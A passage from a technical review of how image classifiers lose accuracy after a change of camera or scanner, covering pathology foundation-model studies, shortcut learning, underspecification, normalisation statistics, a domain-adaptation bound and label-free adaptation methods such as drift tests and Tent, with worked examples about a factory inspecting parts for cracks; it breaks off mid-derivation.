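The loss also depends on the type of imaging. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) compared 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanner in radiology and found a loss in 11. On average, the losses were worst for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. The proposed explanation is that the features in some kinds of image depend more on settings that vary between scanners.

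### Pretrained models on identical slides

All the systems above except Chai and colleagues' pathology models were built before large pretrained models became the usual starting point. Pathology researchers call these foundation models. A typical one is trained on tens of thousands to millions of unlabelled slides, and it turns each small piece of a slide into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers then train a much smaller classifier on the embeddings of their labelled slides.

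*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* explains why this might solve the scanner problem. The training slides come from many laboratories and scanners, so the embeddings should depend less on any one laboratory or scanner than those of a network trained on ordinary photographs.

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on each of five scanners: two different Grundium models, one Philips and two identical Hamamatsus, so the tissue, stain and patients were the same throughout. They tested 13 pathology models and a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. For each model, they trained classifiers to predict tumour grade and the status of three biomarkers, using slides from a public collection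 with more than 40 contributing sites.

The AUC, the usual performance measure, stayed largely similar across scanners, although grading was consistently worse on one of the Grundium machines, which has half the magnification of the others. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three diseased slides score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on one scanner, and three healthy slides score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If another scanner lowers every score by 0.15, each diseased slide still scores higher than each healthy one, so the AUC is a perfect 1 on both scanners. But a laboratory that classifies slides scoring above 0.5 as diseased will miss one of the three diseased slides on the second scanner, because its score fell from 0.6 to 0.45.

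Thiringer and colleagues found shifts of this kind for most pairs of scanners. They also used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well a model's answers for the same slide agreed across the five scanners. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the model and the task.

The lower figure comes from predicting HER2, a biomarker that was positive in only 8.8% of the patients, and chance agreement is high when almost every answer is negative. If a classifier calls about 9% of slides positive on each scanner, a kappa of 0.4 means that its answers still match on roughly 90% of slides. But they differ on more than half of the slides that it calls positive on either scanner. Likewise, in a factory looking for rare defects, an overall agreement of 90% would give very little information about how consistently a classifier identifies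 cracked parts.

Replacing a scanner with another of the same model did almost no harm. With the two Hamamatsu machines, searching for the most similar embedding almost always found the other machine's scan of the same slide. Between the low-magnification Grundium scanner and the Philips scanner, the search succeeded 82% of the time with the best pathology model, CONCHv1.5, and 26% with the worst, Phikon-v2. Larger and newer models weren't reliably better, and the models that were most consistent across scanners were not the most accurate.

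This experiment measures how much a classifier's answers depend on which of five scanners the laboratory uses. It can't measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when it moves from an old scanner to a new one, because the training slides came from many sites and there was no single old scanner.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found a similar dependence on the scanner in lung tissue. They scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six makes and models of scanner and used five pathology models to predict a genetic mutation. For each specimen, they divided the spread of the scores across scanners by the size of the average score. This ratio averaged between 0.32 and 0.45. The scores are log-odds, which are near zero when the classifier is undecided, so a few borderline specimens can inflate the average. The ratio therefore doesn't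 measure the share of diagnoses that changed.

Carloni and colleagues trained a small extra network to give similar outputs for scans of the same specimen from different machines. This reduced the spread by 8% to 69%, and the AUC rose slightly for all five models. A factory could collect the same kind of data by photographing the same parts with both cameras.

### Has pretraining made the problem minor?

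Better pretrained models may lose less accuracy on a new camera. On Chai and colleagues' slides from 74 institutions, the pretrained model UNI-v2 lost 10 points, falling from 94% to 84%, while ResNet-50 lost 35. Chai and colleagues describe the better pretrained models as showing "encouraging robustness" to both staining and scanning. A large pretrained model also lost far less than ResNet-50 in the test of exposure settings that used photographs of a screen.

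Research on retinal scanners provides some support as well. Morelle and Schultz (2024), in *Foundation Models Permit Retinal Layer Segmentation Across OCT Devices*, report that pretrained models outlined retinal layers significantly better than an earlier type of network on makes of scanner that were not in the training data. Outlining is the step that failed in De Fauw and colleagues' system. General-purpose vision models did better across devices than an equally large model specialised in OCT, which suggests that variety in the training images can matter more than their similarity to the task.

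If the task is easy enough, the loss may disappear. In *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, Akebli and Della Mea (2026) tested ten pathology models on slides from a scanner that had been left out of training. Every model still scored close to the maximum at telling slides with bowel tumours from benign ones.

The second task provides the best evidence that a new scanner reduces accuracy. Classifiers sorted small pieces of breast tissue into four types, including invasive and non-invasive growths, using slides from seven scanner models. They lost accuracy on unfamiliar scanners, more than they did on unfamiliar hospitals. Most of the errors were in telling types of epithelium apart, which is a much finer distinction than tumour or no tumour. Scanners and hospitals overlap in this collection, so leaving out a scanner also removes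 some patients and tissue, which makes the comparison between the two losses only approximate.

The loss is much larger in prostate cancer grading. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (Gustafsson and Rantalainen, 2024) used 10,616 biopsy slides from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. A classifier built on the pathology model UNI reached a weighted kappa of 0.888 when trained on slides from both places. When trained only on Radboud slides, it scored 0.247 on Karolinska slides. Scores fell substantially for all twelve models in the study.

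The two hospitals differ in laboratory procedures as well as scanners, so 0.247 doesn't measure the effect of the scanner alone. The mix of grades explains only a little of the loss, because the loss remained large when Gustafsson and Rantalainen used equal numbers of every grade for both hospitals. Adding more Radboud slides to the training set improved scores on Radboud slides but not on Karolinska ones. Replacing even a modest share of the Radboud training slides with Karolinska slides brought the Karolinska score close to that of a model trained entirely on Karolinska slides.

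This may explain why the classifiers of Thiringer and colleagues kept a similar AUC on all five scanners. Their labelled slides came from many sites, whereas the Radboud classifier was trained on slides from only one. If this explanation is right, broad pretraining does not protect the small classifier on top when all of its labelled examples come from one place. The explanation is likely but not certain, because the two studies also differ in other ways, including the organ and the measure. It is still a concern for the factory, whose labelled photographs all come from one camera.

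Other studies examined the embeddings. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models and found that the embeddings predicted a slide's hospital more accurately than its cancer type. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a simple classifier identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one model.

De Jong and colleagues found that such traces cause errors. A misclassified picture tended to resemble pictures of a different cancer from the same hospital. The pairs of photographs from a phone and an older camera showed a similar pattern.

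*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 20 models and found that all of them encoded technical differences between hospitals to some extent. Choosing a more robust model and correcting its embeddings reduced the resulting errors but did not eliminate them. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) gives a possible reason. A change of scanner seems to move all the embeddings by roughly the same amount in the same direction. Subtraction could undo such a shift, but corrections of this kind remove only part of the difference.

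Developers have begun to train models to handle scanner changes. *HERO* (2026) describes a pathology model trained on about 575,000 slides from three scanner platforms. The model scored highest on Kömen and colleagues' robustness benchmark, although it was trained on far fewer slides than its closest competitors. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) fine-tunes existing models on matched images of the same tissue under different stains and scanners, which makes the models' embeddings more robust to both.

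However, choosing the model with the best robustness score may not be enough. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that 20 models ranked in much the same order on three benchmarks that compare hospitals. The order changes when only the scanner differs. Virchow2 was the most robust model in Akebli and Della Mea's tests, but its embeddings were among the least stable when Thiringer and colleagues scanned the same slides with different scanners. CONCH was among the most stable in that comparison, but among the weakest in the move from Radboud to Karolinska.

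On balance, pretraining has greatly reduced the accuracy that classifiers lose on a new camera, and it may have eliminated the loss for coarse distinctions. Classifiers still lose accuracy on fine distinctions, especially when all the labelled examples come from one device. A factory that looks for hairline cracks with labels from a single camera is one such case. There is also much less evidence for ordinary cameras than for slide scanners, so the factory's engineers would have to measure the loss on their own parts.

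### The losses side by side

Percentages in the table are shares of correct answers, and "after" means on the new device, before any retraining or correction. The scores use different measures, so only the two figures within a row can be compared.

| Study | Source device | Target device | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Fauw and colleagues | Topcon retinal scanner | Heidelberg Spectralis | Two-stage network | 94.5% | 53.4% |
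| De Fauw and colleagues | Topcon retinal scanner | Zeiss Cirrus | Two-stage network | 94.5% | 83.6% |
| Basart | Newer Street View camera | Older Street View camera | ResNet-50 | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Eye camera, brand A | Brands B to E | ResNet-50 | κ 0.877 | κ 0.737–0.811 |
| Aubreville | One slide scanner | Another slide scanner | Dividing-cell detector | F1 0.683 | F1 0.325 |
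| Gustafsson and Rantalainen | Radboud scanner and laboratory | Karolinska scanners and laboratory | UNI with a small classifier | κ 0.888 (both sites mixed) | κ 0.247 |
| Thiringer and colleagues | Many sites | Five slide scanners, same slides | 13 pathology models and a ResNet-50 | No single source scanner | Similar AUC; agreement between scanners κ 0.4–0.85 |

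## Why does a high test score not carry over to a new camera?

A test score measures how well a classifier does on pictures like the test pictures. If the old camera took all of them, a classifier that recognises cracks in any clear photograph and one that recognises them only in the old camera's pictures can both score 98%, so we can't tell from the score which kind we have.

### Shortcuts

Suppose the factory collected its training pictures with two cameras. One hung over the conveyor, and the other stood on a desk where inspectors photographed most of the parts they rejected. The desk camera took 950 of the 1,000 pictures of defective parts and 50 of the 1,000 pictures of sound parts. A classifier that ignored the parts and labelled every desk picture defective and every conveyor picture sound would be right on 1,900 of the 2,000 pictures, or 95%. A random split gives the test set the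 same proportions, so the classifier would score about 95% there too. If the factory then replaced both cameras with one whose pictures resembled those from the conveyor, the classifier would pass nearly every defective part.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such rules shortcuts. They do well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions, such as real use. Training data can easily lead a classifier to learn them. For example, *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) describes a collection of brain scans in which almost all the images without a tumour come from a single source.

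A network can use this kind of shortcut only if it can tell where a picture came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to name which of 12 research collections a picture belonged to. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. Because some collections had more street scenes and others more single objects, they repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five collections. Accuracy was 61%, against 20% by chance, although the cars also differed, with more side views in one collection and more racing cars in another. Programs that recognised cars did much worse outside the collection they were trained on. Their average precision, which measures how well a program ranks pictures with cars above pictures without, fell from 53.4% to 27.5%.

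Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of guessing which collection a picture came from, using three huge collections of internet pictures and a modern network. The network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. When Liu and He divided one collection into three at random, the network did no better than chance on new pictures, so it must have found real differences between the original three.

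Researchers disagree about what those differences are. Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise, changed the colours or shrank them to 32×32 pixels, and accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%. They concluded that the network used more than faint technical traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that the collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and that resizing them all to one size leaves traces that survive these changes. They subtracted each picture from a shrunken and re-enlarged copy of itself and trained networks on only the remainder. Accuracy was 88% to 89%, slightly higher than with whole pictures.

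But that remainder still contains the outlines of objects, and *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) found that networks can usually identify the collection from outlines alone. Saleknia and Sabokrou's second test is more convincing. They gave the networks meaningless computer-generated textures, 100 pixels wide, and the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to the collection in which pictures of that size are most common. The networks probably use both content and traces.

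None of this proves that a classifier trained to find cracks would rely on the camera. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) argues, for scanners, that stronger evidence requires changing the trace or breaking its link with the label. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues controlled the link between JPEG compression and label in ImageNet. They assigned each class one of 22 compression settings, then gave each training picture its class's setting with a fixed probability and a random setting otherwise. As they raised the probability, a ResNet-50 became more accurate on test pictures with the same link. Its accuracy on the ordinary test pictures did not noticeably drop while the link was weak, but fell once the link was strong.

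Another experiment tested real camera settings, using three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs. The more strongly certain settings were correlated with certain subjects in the training set, the more the resulting model's success at matching photographs depended on whether the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the picture being matched.

A feature only loosely linked to the correct label in training can be enough to reverse a classifier's answers on images where the link doesn't hold. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible in the X-ray. In the training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the others. The network's AUC was 0.995 on test cases where the presence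 or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis and 0.23 where it did not, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The network had still learned something about lungs. Kina and Petersen adjusted its scores separately for patients with and without drains, and the AUC became 0.73 in both groups. A factory always knows which camera took a picture, so it could adjust the scores for each camera in the same way, but it would first need labelled pictures from each one.

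Evidence from a working hospital is harder to interpret because many variables change together. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays. One identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00. Another detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78 on an ordinary test set. That AUC fell to 0.67 when the team chose test X-rays so that fractures were equally common across patient traits, and to 0.52, about the same as guessing, when they also balanced scanners, departments and other hospital variables. The experiment can't isolate how much of the further drop was due to the scanner. An earlier fracture detector by another team kept an AUC of 0.99 in a similar test that balanced fewer variables, so a network does not have to depend on such variables to detect fractures.

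If a factory's training pictures all came from one camera, its classifier can't have learned a shortcut between camera and label, because a trace found in every picture can't separate sound parts from defective ones. The classifier may still fail on a new camera.

### Underspecification

Say that a crack leaves two signs in the old camera's pictures: a dark line, and bright edges that the camera's sharpening adds on either side. Let d be the strength of the dark line and b the strength of the bright edges. Both are 1 for a cracked part and 0 for a sound one. The classifier computes

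score = w × d + (1 − w) × b

and rejects the part if the score is above 0.5. Any weight w between 0 and 1 gives perfect results on the old camera, so neither training nor testing can favour one value over another. The new camera doesn't sharpen, so a crack now has d = 0.8 and b = 0, and its score is 0.8w. A classifier with w = 0.9 gives it 0.72 and rejects the part. A classifier with w = 0.3 gives it 0.24 and lets it through.

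*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which model the engineers get may depend on the random seed, the number that determines the network's random starting values. This problem differs from a shortcut, where the wrong rule scores better than the right one on the training data. Here the two rules score equally well, so the procedure does not favor the right one.

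D'Amour and colleagues tested this with a network that detects diabetic retinopathy. Ten times, they took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on retinal photographs from the United States and India, changing only the random starting values for the further training. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and they also tested the ten models on photographs from a fifth.

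The models' AUCs varied more on the fifth camera type than on the ordinary test. The fifth camera's test set was much smaller (287 cases against 3,712), which makes scores vary more, but the difference in spread was still statistically significant after accounting for this (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models also had almost the same calibration (how well a model's stated probabilities match how often the disease is present) on each of the four familiar camera types, but markedly different calibration on the fifth. A hospital could therefore have picked either model based on the old cameras, and its choice would have led to quite different probabilities on the new one.

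That result covers only one unfamiliar camera and ten models. A larger experiment in the same work used ImageNet pictures with artificial damage at its strongest setting. The table shows average accuracy ± the standard deviation between models. BiT is a larger network pretrained on many more pictures.

| Test pictures | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
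| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |

Among the ResNet-50 models, the spread in accuracy was 24 times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a model's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. But average accuracy fell by 56 points, and the random seed accounts for only a few points either way. Underspecification explains why models with equal test scores differ on a new camera better than it explains why they all lose accuracy. A factory could train ten copies of its classifier and keep the one that does best on the new camera, but even that copy might be poor.

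### Normalisation statistics from the old camera

A more mechanical cause affects every copy. A neural network processes a picture in layers, and each layer computes features, numbers that measure patterns such as thin dark lines. Many networks rescale these features with batch normalisation. For a feature with value x, the layer computes

y = a × (x − μ) / σ + b

where μ is the feature's mean, σ is its standard deviation, and a and b are parameters that the network learns. (Here b has nothing to do with the bright edges above.) During training, the layer calculates μ and σ from the current batch of pictures and keeps a running average. In use, it normally applies the stored averages to every picture. After a camera change, those averages still describe the old camera.

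For example, a feature that responds to thin dark lines might have μ = 10 and σ = 2 on the old camera, with a = 1 and b = 0 for simplicity. The next layer might treat any value above 1 as a sign of a crack. A new camera that produces softer images might reduce every response by, say, 30%, while one that sharpens more might raise them by 50%.

| Camera | Part | Feature x | Normalised value (x − 10) / 2 | Above 1? |
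|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Sound | 9 | −0.5 | No |
| Old | Cracked | 14 | 2 | Yes |
| New, softer | Sound | 6.3 | −1.85 | No |
| New, softer | Cracked | 9.8 | −0.1 | No |
| New, sharper | Sound | 13.5 | 1.75 | Yes |
| New, sharper | Cracked | 21 | 5.5 | Yes |

The network misses the crack with the softer camera and raises a false alarm on the sound part with the sharper one, even though the cracked part still gives a much stronger response than the sound part with either camera. If the mix of parts is the same, the correct mean and standard deviation for the softer camera would be 7 and 1.4. The cracked part would then score (9.8 − 7) / 1.4 = 2, as it did with the original camera, so re-estimating the statistics would correct the error in this example. In a real network, however, the error passes through dozens of layers, and a new camera rarely scales every response by the same factor.

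Vision transformers, a common design for large pretrained models, usually calculate the mean and standard deviation from each picture instead of using stored values. But engineers often reintroduce the problem by standardising the model's final features with statistics from the source before training a small classifier on them.

In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) built classifiers in this way from 15 pretrained models to sort white blood cells into five types. The F1 score, averaged over the types, was at least 0.98 on the source collection but fell by 34% to 72% on collections with other imaging equipment, laboratories and stains. The main change they could measure was in the mean of each feature. But their best correction of the means and spreads raised the F1 score by only about 0.06 on average, so shifts in these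 statistics probably account for a minor part of the loss.

The classifiers' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy on the other collections. The average gap between the two was 0.4 percentage points on the source but 35 points on the other collections, mostly because the classifiers assigned high confidence to wrong answers.

### A bound on the error

Learning theory offers a general limit on how many mistakes a classifier can make on a new camera. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for a classifier h with two possible labels,

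ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ

Here ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the error rates of classifier h on the target and the source. The divergence D compares how often two classifiers disagree on the old camera's pictures with how often they disagree on the new camera's. It is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of classifiers the engineers could have trained. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single one of those classifiers can achieve.

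To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the new camera, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their disagreement rate there. That disagreement rate is at most D higher than on the old camera. On the old camera, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). The two errors of h* sum to λ, so adding these up gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ.

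For the factory, ε_S(h) is the 2% error rate on the old camera, apart from sampling error. Underspecification raises D. The classifiers with w = 0.9 and w = 0.3 agree on every old picture but disagree on every cracked part the new camera photographs, so if 4% of the parts are cracked, D is at least 0.04. Loss of information raises λ. If the new camera can't show the hairline cracks in 4% of the parts, every classifier has an error rate of at least 4% on its pictures, and λ is at least 0.04. λ also rises if identical pixel values mean "sound" on one camera and "defective" on the other, because no single rule can be right about both. Making the two cameras' pictures look alike may reduce D, but it doesn't guarantee that λ is small.

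The bound is usually too loose to predict the loss. If a network can learn to recognise the camera perfectly, as Badgeley and colleagues' network nearly did with scanners, the set includes one classifier that calls every old-camera picture sound and every new-camera picture defective, and another that calls everything sound. These two never disagree on the old camera and always disagree on the new one, so D is 1. Even if λ is zero, the bound then limits the factory's error rate on the new camera only to 102%.

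D is so large because it depends on the worst pair of classifiers in the set, and the factory's own classifier may behave like neither. Training only a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained model shrinks the set and may reduce D, but D may still be large, since the simple classifiers described earlier could identify a slide's hospital from its embeddings. Engineers also need labelled pictures from the new camera to calculate λ, and with those they could measure the error directly.

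### Do better test scores still help?

Test scores give some information about performance under new conditions. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another standard collection, by closely following the original procedures. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, calls this one of the clearest examples of the gap between benchmarks and real use, because accuracy fell by 3% to 15% although nothing obvious had changed. But models that scored higher on the original tests also tended to score higher on the new ones.

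*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports a strong correlation between models' accuracy on test data like their training data and their accuracy on shifted data. The correlation held for many models and several kinds of shift, including wildlife photographs from camera traps not used in training. It was weaker for some kinds of artificial image damage and for Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node slides from five hospitals.

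Accuracy can fall sharply on a new camera even when old and new scores are strongly correlated. Suppose that three classifiers score 90%, 94% and 98% on the old camera and 50%, 58% and 66% on the new one. The correlation is perfect, and choosing the classifier with the highest old score is the right decision, but that classifier still loses 32 points. To know how much accuracy will drop on a particular camera, engineers need labelled pictures from that camera or some other way to estimate accuracy on it.

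The correlation also tends to weaken when the models are nearly tied. Sharma and Tapadiva's 15 models all scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on the source. The rank correlation between these scores and those on the most different collection was only 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best model on the source ranked tenth there. Across all 12 pairings of source and target collections, the median rank correlation was 0.45, and in eight pairings the best model on the source was not the best on the target.

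These results are consistent if large differences in test score reflect real differences in ability, while small ones mostly reflect chance and details of the source. D'Amour and colleagues likewise note that larger models with more training data tend to do better on both ordinary and harder tests, but that among copies of the same model trained with different seeds, scores on the two kinds of test show little connection. An engineer can reasonably prefer a classifier that scores 98% to one that scores 85%. But if the candidates score 97.9%, 98.2% and 98.4% on 1,000 photographs, the best and worst differ by only five photographs, and the order could easily be reversed on the new camera.

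## How far can a system adapt with unlabelled images alone?

Collecting unlabelled photographs from a new camera takes almost no extra work. A factory that inspects 10,000 parts a day has 10,000 of them by the first evening, whereas an inspector has to spend time on every label. Interactive learning is only worth that time if it does better than a system that uses the unlabelled photographs alone.

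Unlabelled images can help a classifier interpret an ambiguous one. A post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a handwritten character that could be a "2" with a loop or an "a". Seen on its own, the character is more likely to be a "2". But if the same person writes 2s without loops elsewhere, it is probably an "a", and a program can work that out without any labels for that person's writing. The post mentions adapting image classifiers to new cameras as another use of this approach. The handwriting inference depends on the assumption that a person forms a given character in much the same way each time, and every method of adapting without labels needs some assumption of this kind.

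### Noticing the change

Engineers know when they have installed a new camera, but they may need a test to detect changes in the pictures caused by a software update or a lens that slowly slips out of focus, which might otherwise go unnoticed.

Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, proposed a test that uses only the classifier's confidence values. When engineers install the system, they run it on a large set of pictures while someone makes sure that conditions are normal, and they store the confidence values as a reference. Later, the program compares the most recent m pictures with that reference. Let F_ref(c) be the share of reference pictures with a confidence of c or less, and F_new(c) the same share among the recent pictures. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which gives the test its name, is the largest gap between the two:

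D = max over c of |F_new(c) − F_ref(c)|

Chance alone produces a small gap even if nothing has changed. The program therefore raises an alarm only if D is greater than

θ ≈ √( ln(2/α) / 2m )

where α is the rate of false alarms that the engineers will accept. With α = 1%, the threshold is about 0.05 for 1,000 pictures and 0.16 for 100. Suppose that 20% of the reference pictures had a confidence below 0.95, and that after a software update 30% do. The gap is at least 0.10, so a batch of 1,000 pictures would almost certainly trigger the alarm and a batch of 100 probably would not. A factory that tests one batch an hour around the clock should also expect a false alarm about every four days.

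Sun and Lampert tried the test on five networks, using 100,000 ImageNet pictures altered to imitate camera faults. It reliably detected blur and, with moderately large batches, swapped red and blue channels. For two of the networks, it missed mild noise (a standard deviation of 5 pixel levels) even with large batches. For NASNetAlarge, the most accurate of the five, it also failed to detect when every pixel value was halved.

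On a camera with the γ = 2.2 curve, halving the pixel values corresponds to losing almost four-fifths of the light. The simulated overexposure was milder than real overexposure, because it moved all pixel values towards white without clipping any, whereas an overexposed sensor loses the detail in bright areas.

The experiments also show that a simpler alarm, triggered only by a drop in average confidence, isn't enough. The networks became more confident on pictures of bobcats, which were not among their labels. NASNetAlarge was more confident about images of random black and white pixels than about ordinary photographs, and labelled all of them "window screen". KS(conf) can detect such cases because it tests for a change in either direction.

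An alarm doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, since a rise in the share of cracked parts could trigger it too. Accuracy may also fall without triggering an alarm. Sun and Lampert used no labels, so we can't tell whether NASNetAlarge stayed accurate under the mild noise or made more mistakes with the same confidence.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A classifier's average confidence can be used to estimate its accuracy without labels, but only if the confidence values are still right on average. In Sharma and Tapadiva's blood-cell experiment, average confidence and accuracy differed by 35 points after a change of equipment and laboratory.

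Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured how far the means and spreads of a network's features had moved from their training values, and fitted a straight line relating this distance to accuracy. The line's accuracy estimates were off by 1 to 2 percentage points on average when it was fitted to images with the same kind of damage, and by 5 to 15 when the damage was different but related. An error of 5 to 15 points makes the estimate nearly useless for a factory whose classifier has dropped from 98% to 90%.

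Better methods can reduce such errors, but they still require some knowledge of the shift. The 2022 paper *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proves that no method of estimating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy works for every kind of shift.

### Pooling reports from many phones

A company whose app runs on thousands of phones can get further evidence by comparing the phones. *Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this without user feedback. Each phone flags a picture if the classifier's confidence is below 0.9. It sends the result to a shared log with the phone's identity, the time and the place, and the system adds the weather.

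Individual flags are unreliable. On a set of pictures, half of them artificially damaged, the flags reached an F1 score of about 0.73, while flagging every picture would have scored 0.67. Nazar therefore looks for circumstances in which flags are unusually common.

Suppose that phones in New York and Helsinki send five reports. Both reports from snowy weather are flagged, but only one of the three from clear weather is. Flags are three times as common in snow, so snow is the leading candidate for the cause. New York is another candidate, because two of its three reports are flagged, compared with one of two from Helsinki. Nazar then clears the flags from the snowy reports and checks again. Only one of the three New York reports is still flagged, which is below the required 51%, so Nazar drops New York and identifies snow as the cause.

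This works only if the log records the real cause. Hao and colleagues give the example of a lens manufacturer whose lenses spoil the pictures. If the log doesn't record who made each lens, Nazar may attribute the problem to a phone model or a city instead. A company with cameras on many production lines could avoid this by logging each camera's lens, sensor and software version. Nazar's tests were also easier than real use would be, because Hao and colleagues added artificial snow, rain and fog to the pictures.

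### Correcting colour and exposure

The simplest remedy changes the pictures and leaves the classifier alone. Say that pixel values on the old camera averaged 130 with a standard deviation of 40, and that on the new one they average 110 with a standard deviation of 32. A program can convert each new value v to

v′ = 130 + (v − 110) × 40/32

so that 94, for example, becomes 110. If it does this separately for red, green and blue, it also removes an even colour cast. The networks that translate pictures between brands of retinal camera are a far more elaborate version of this idea.

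An engineer can photograph a card of printed greys and colours with each camera and match the two pictures. This needs no labels either, and it doesn't assume that both cameras saw a similar mix of parts. But it corrects only colour and brightness, so the classifier still receives unfamiliar pictures if the new lens is softer or the new sensor noisier.

### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

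A similar correction is possible inside the network, where batch normalisation still uses the old camera's means and standard deviations. Schneider and colleagues replaced them with a weighted average of the old statistics and those of n new pictures:

μ = (N × μ_old + n × μ_new) / (N + n)

and the same for the variance, σ². The number N sets how much weight the old statistics keep.

In the earlier example, the softer camera lowered a feature's mean from 10 to 7 and its standard deviation from 2 to 1.4. With N = 16 and n = 48, the mean used for normalisation becomes 7.75 and the standard deviation 1.57. The cracked part that the network missed, with a feature value of 9.8, now gets a normalised value of (9.8 − 7.75) / 1.57 = 1.3, which is above the cutoff of 1 again.

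Schneider and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test pictures with artificial blur, noise and other damage. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. It reached 48.6% with only eight pictures at a time, and using more than 32 to 64, which a factory would collect in minutes, added little.

The method assumes that the change affects all the pictures in much the same way. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled different kinds of damage together, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A new camera fits this assumption well because it alters every picture. They mention visual quality inspection as a task that could benefit.

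It also assumes an ordinary mix of parts. If an inspector sends a tray of only cracked parts past the softer camera, the feature's mean in that batch is about 9.8. If the network uses only the batch's own statistics, a typical cracked part then gets a normalised value of 0, and the network would pass the whole tray.

Broad pretraining seems to leave less for the method to correct. Replacing the stored statistics did not help a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and it made a larger version of that network slightly worse. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) also reports mixed results with pretrained networks, and weaker results on natural shifts than on artificial damage. The method usually doesn't apply to vision transformers, because most have no stored statistics to replace.

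### Minimising entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went a step further. Their method, Tent, also adjusts a and b, the learned parameters that stretch and shift each normalised feature. For each batch of new pictures, it does the following:

1. It calculates μ and σ from the batch.
2. It classifies the pictures and computes H, the average entropy of the answers.
3. It changes a and b slightly in the direction that lowers H:

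a ← a − η × ∂H/∂a

b ← b − η × ∂H/∂b

Here ∂H/∂a is the rate at which H changes as a increases, and η is a small step size. The new values apply from the next batch. The network's other parameters stay fixed, and a and b make up less than 1% of the total.

Tent assumes that a network's confident answers are usually right, so that adjustments which make it more confident also make it more accurate. To see what can go wrong, imagine a network that computes a single score z and calls a part "sound" if z is positive. The probability it gives to "sound" is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). With natural logarithms, the entropy changes with z at the rate

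∂H/∂z = −z × p × (1 − p)

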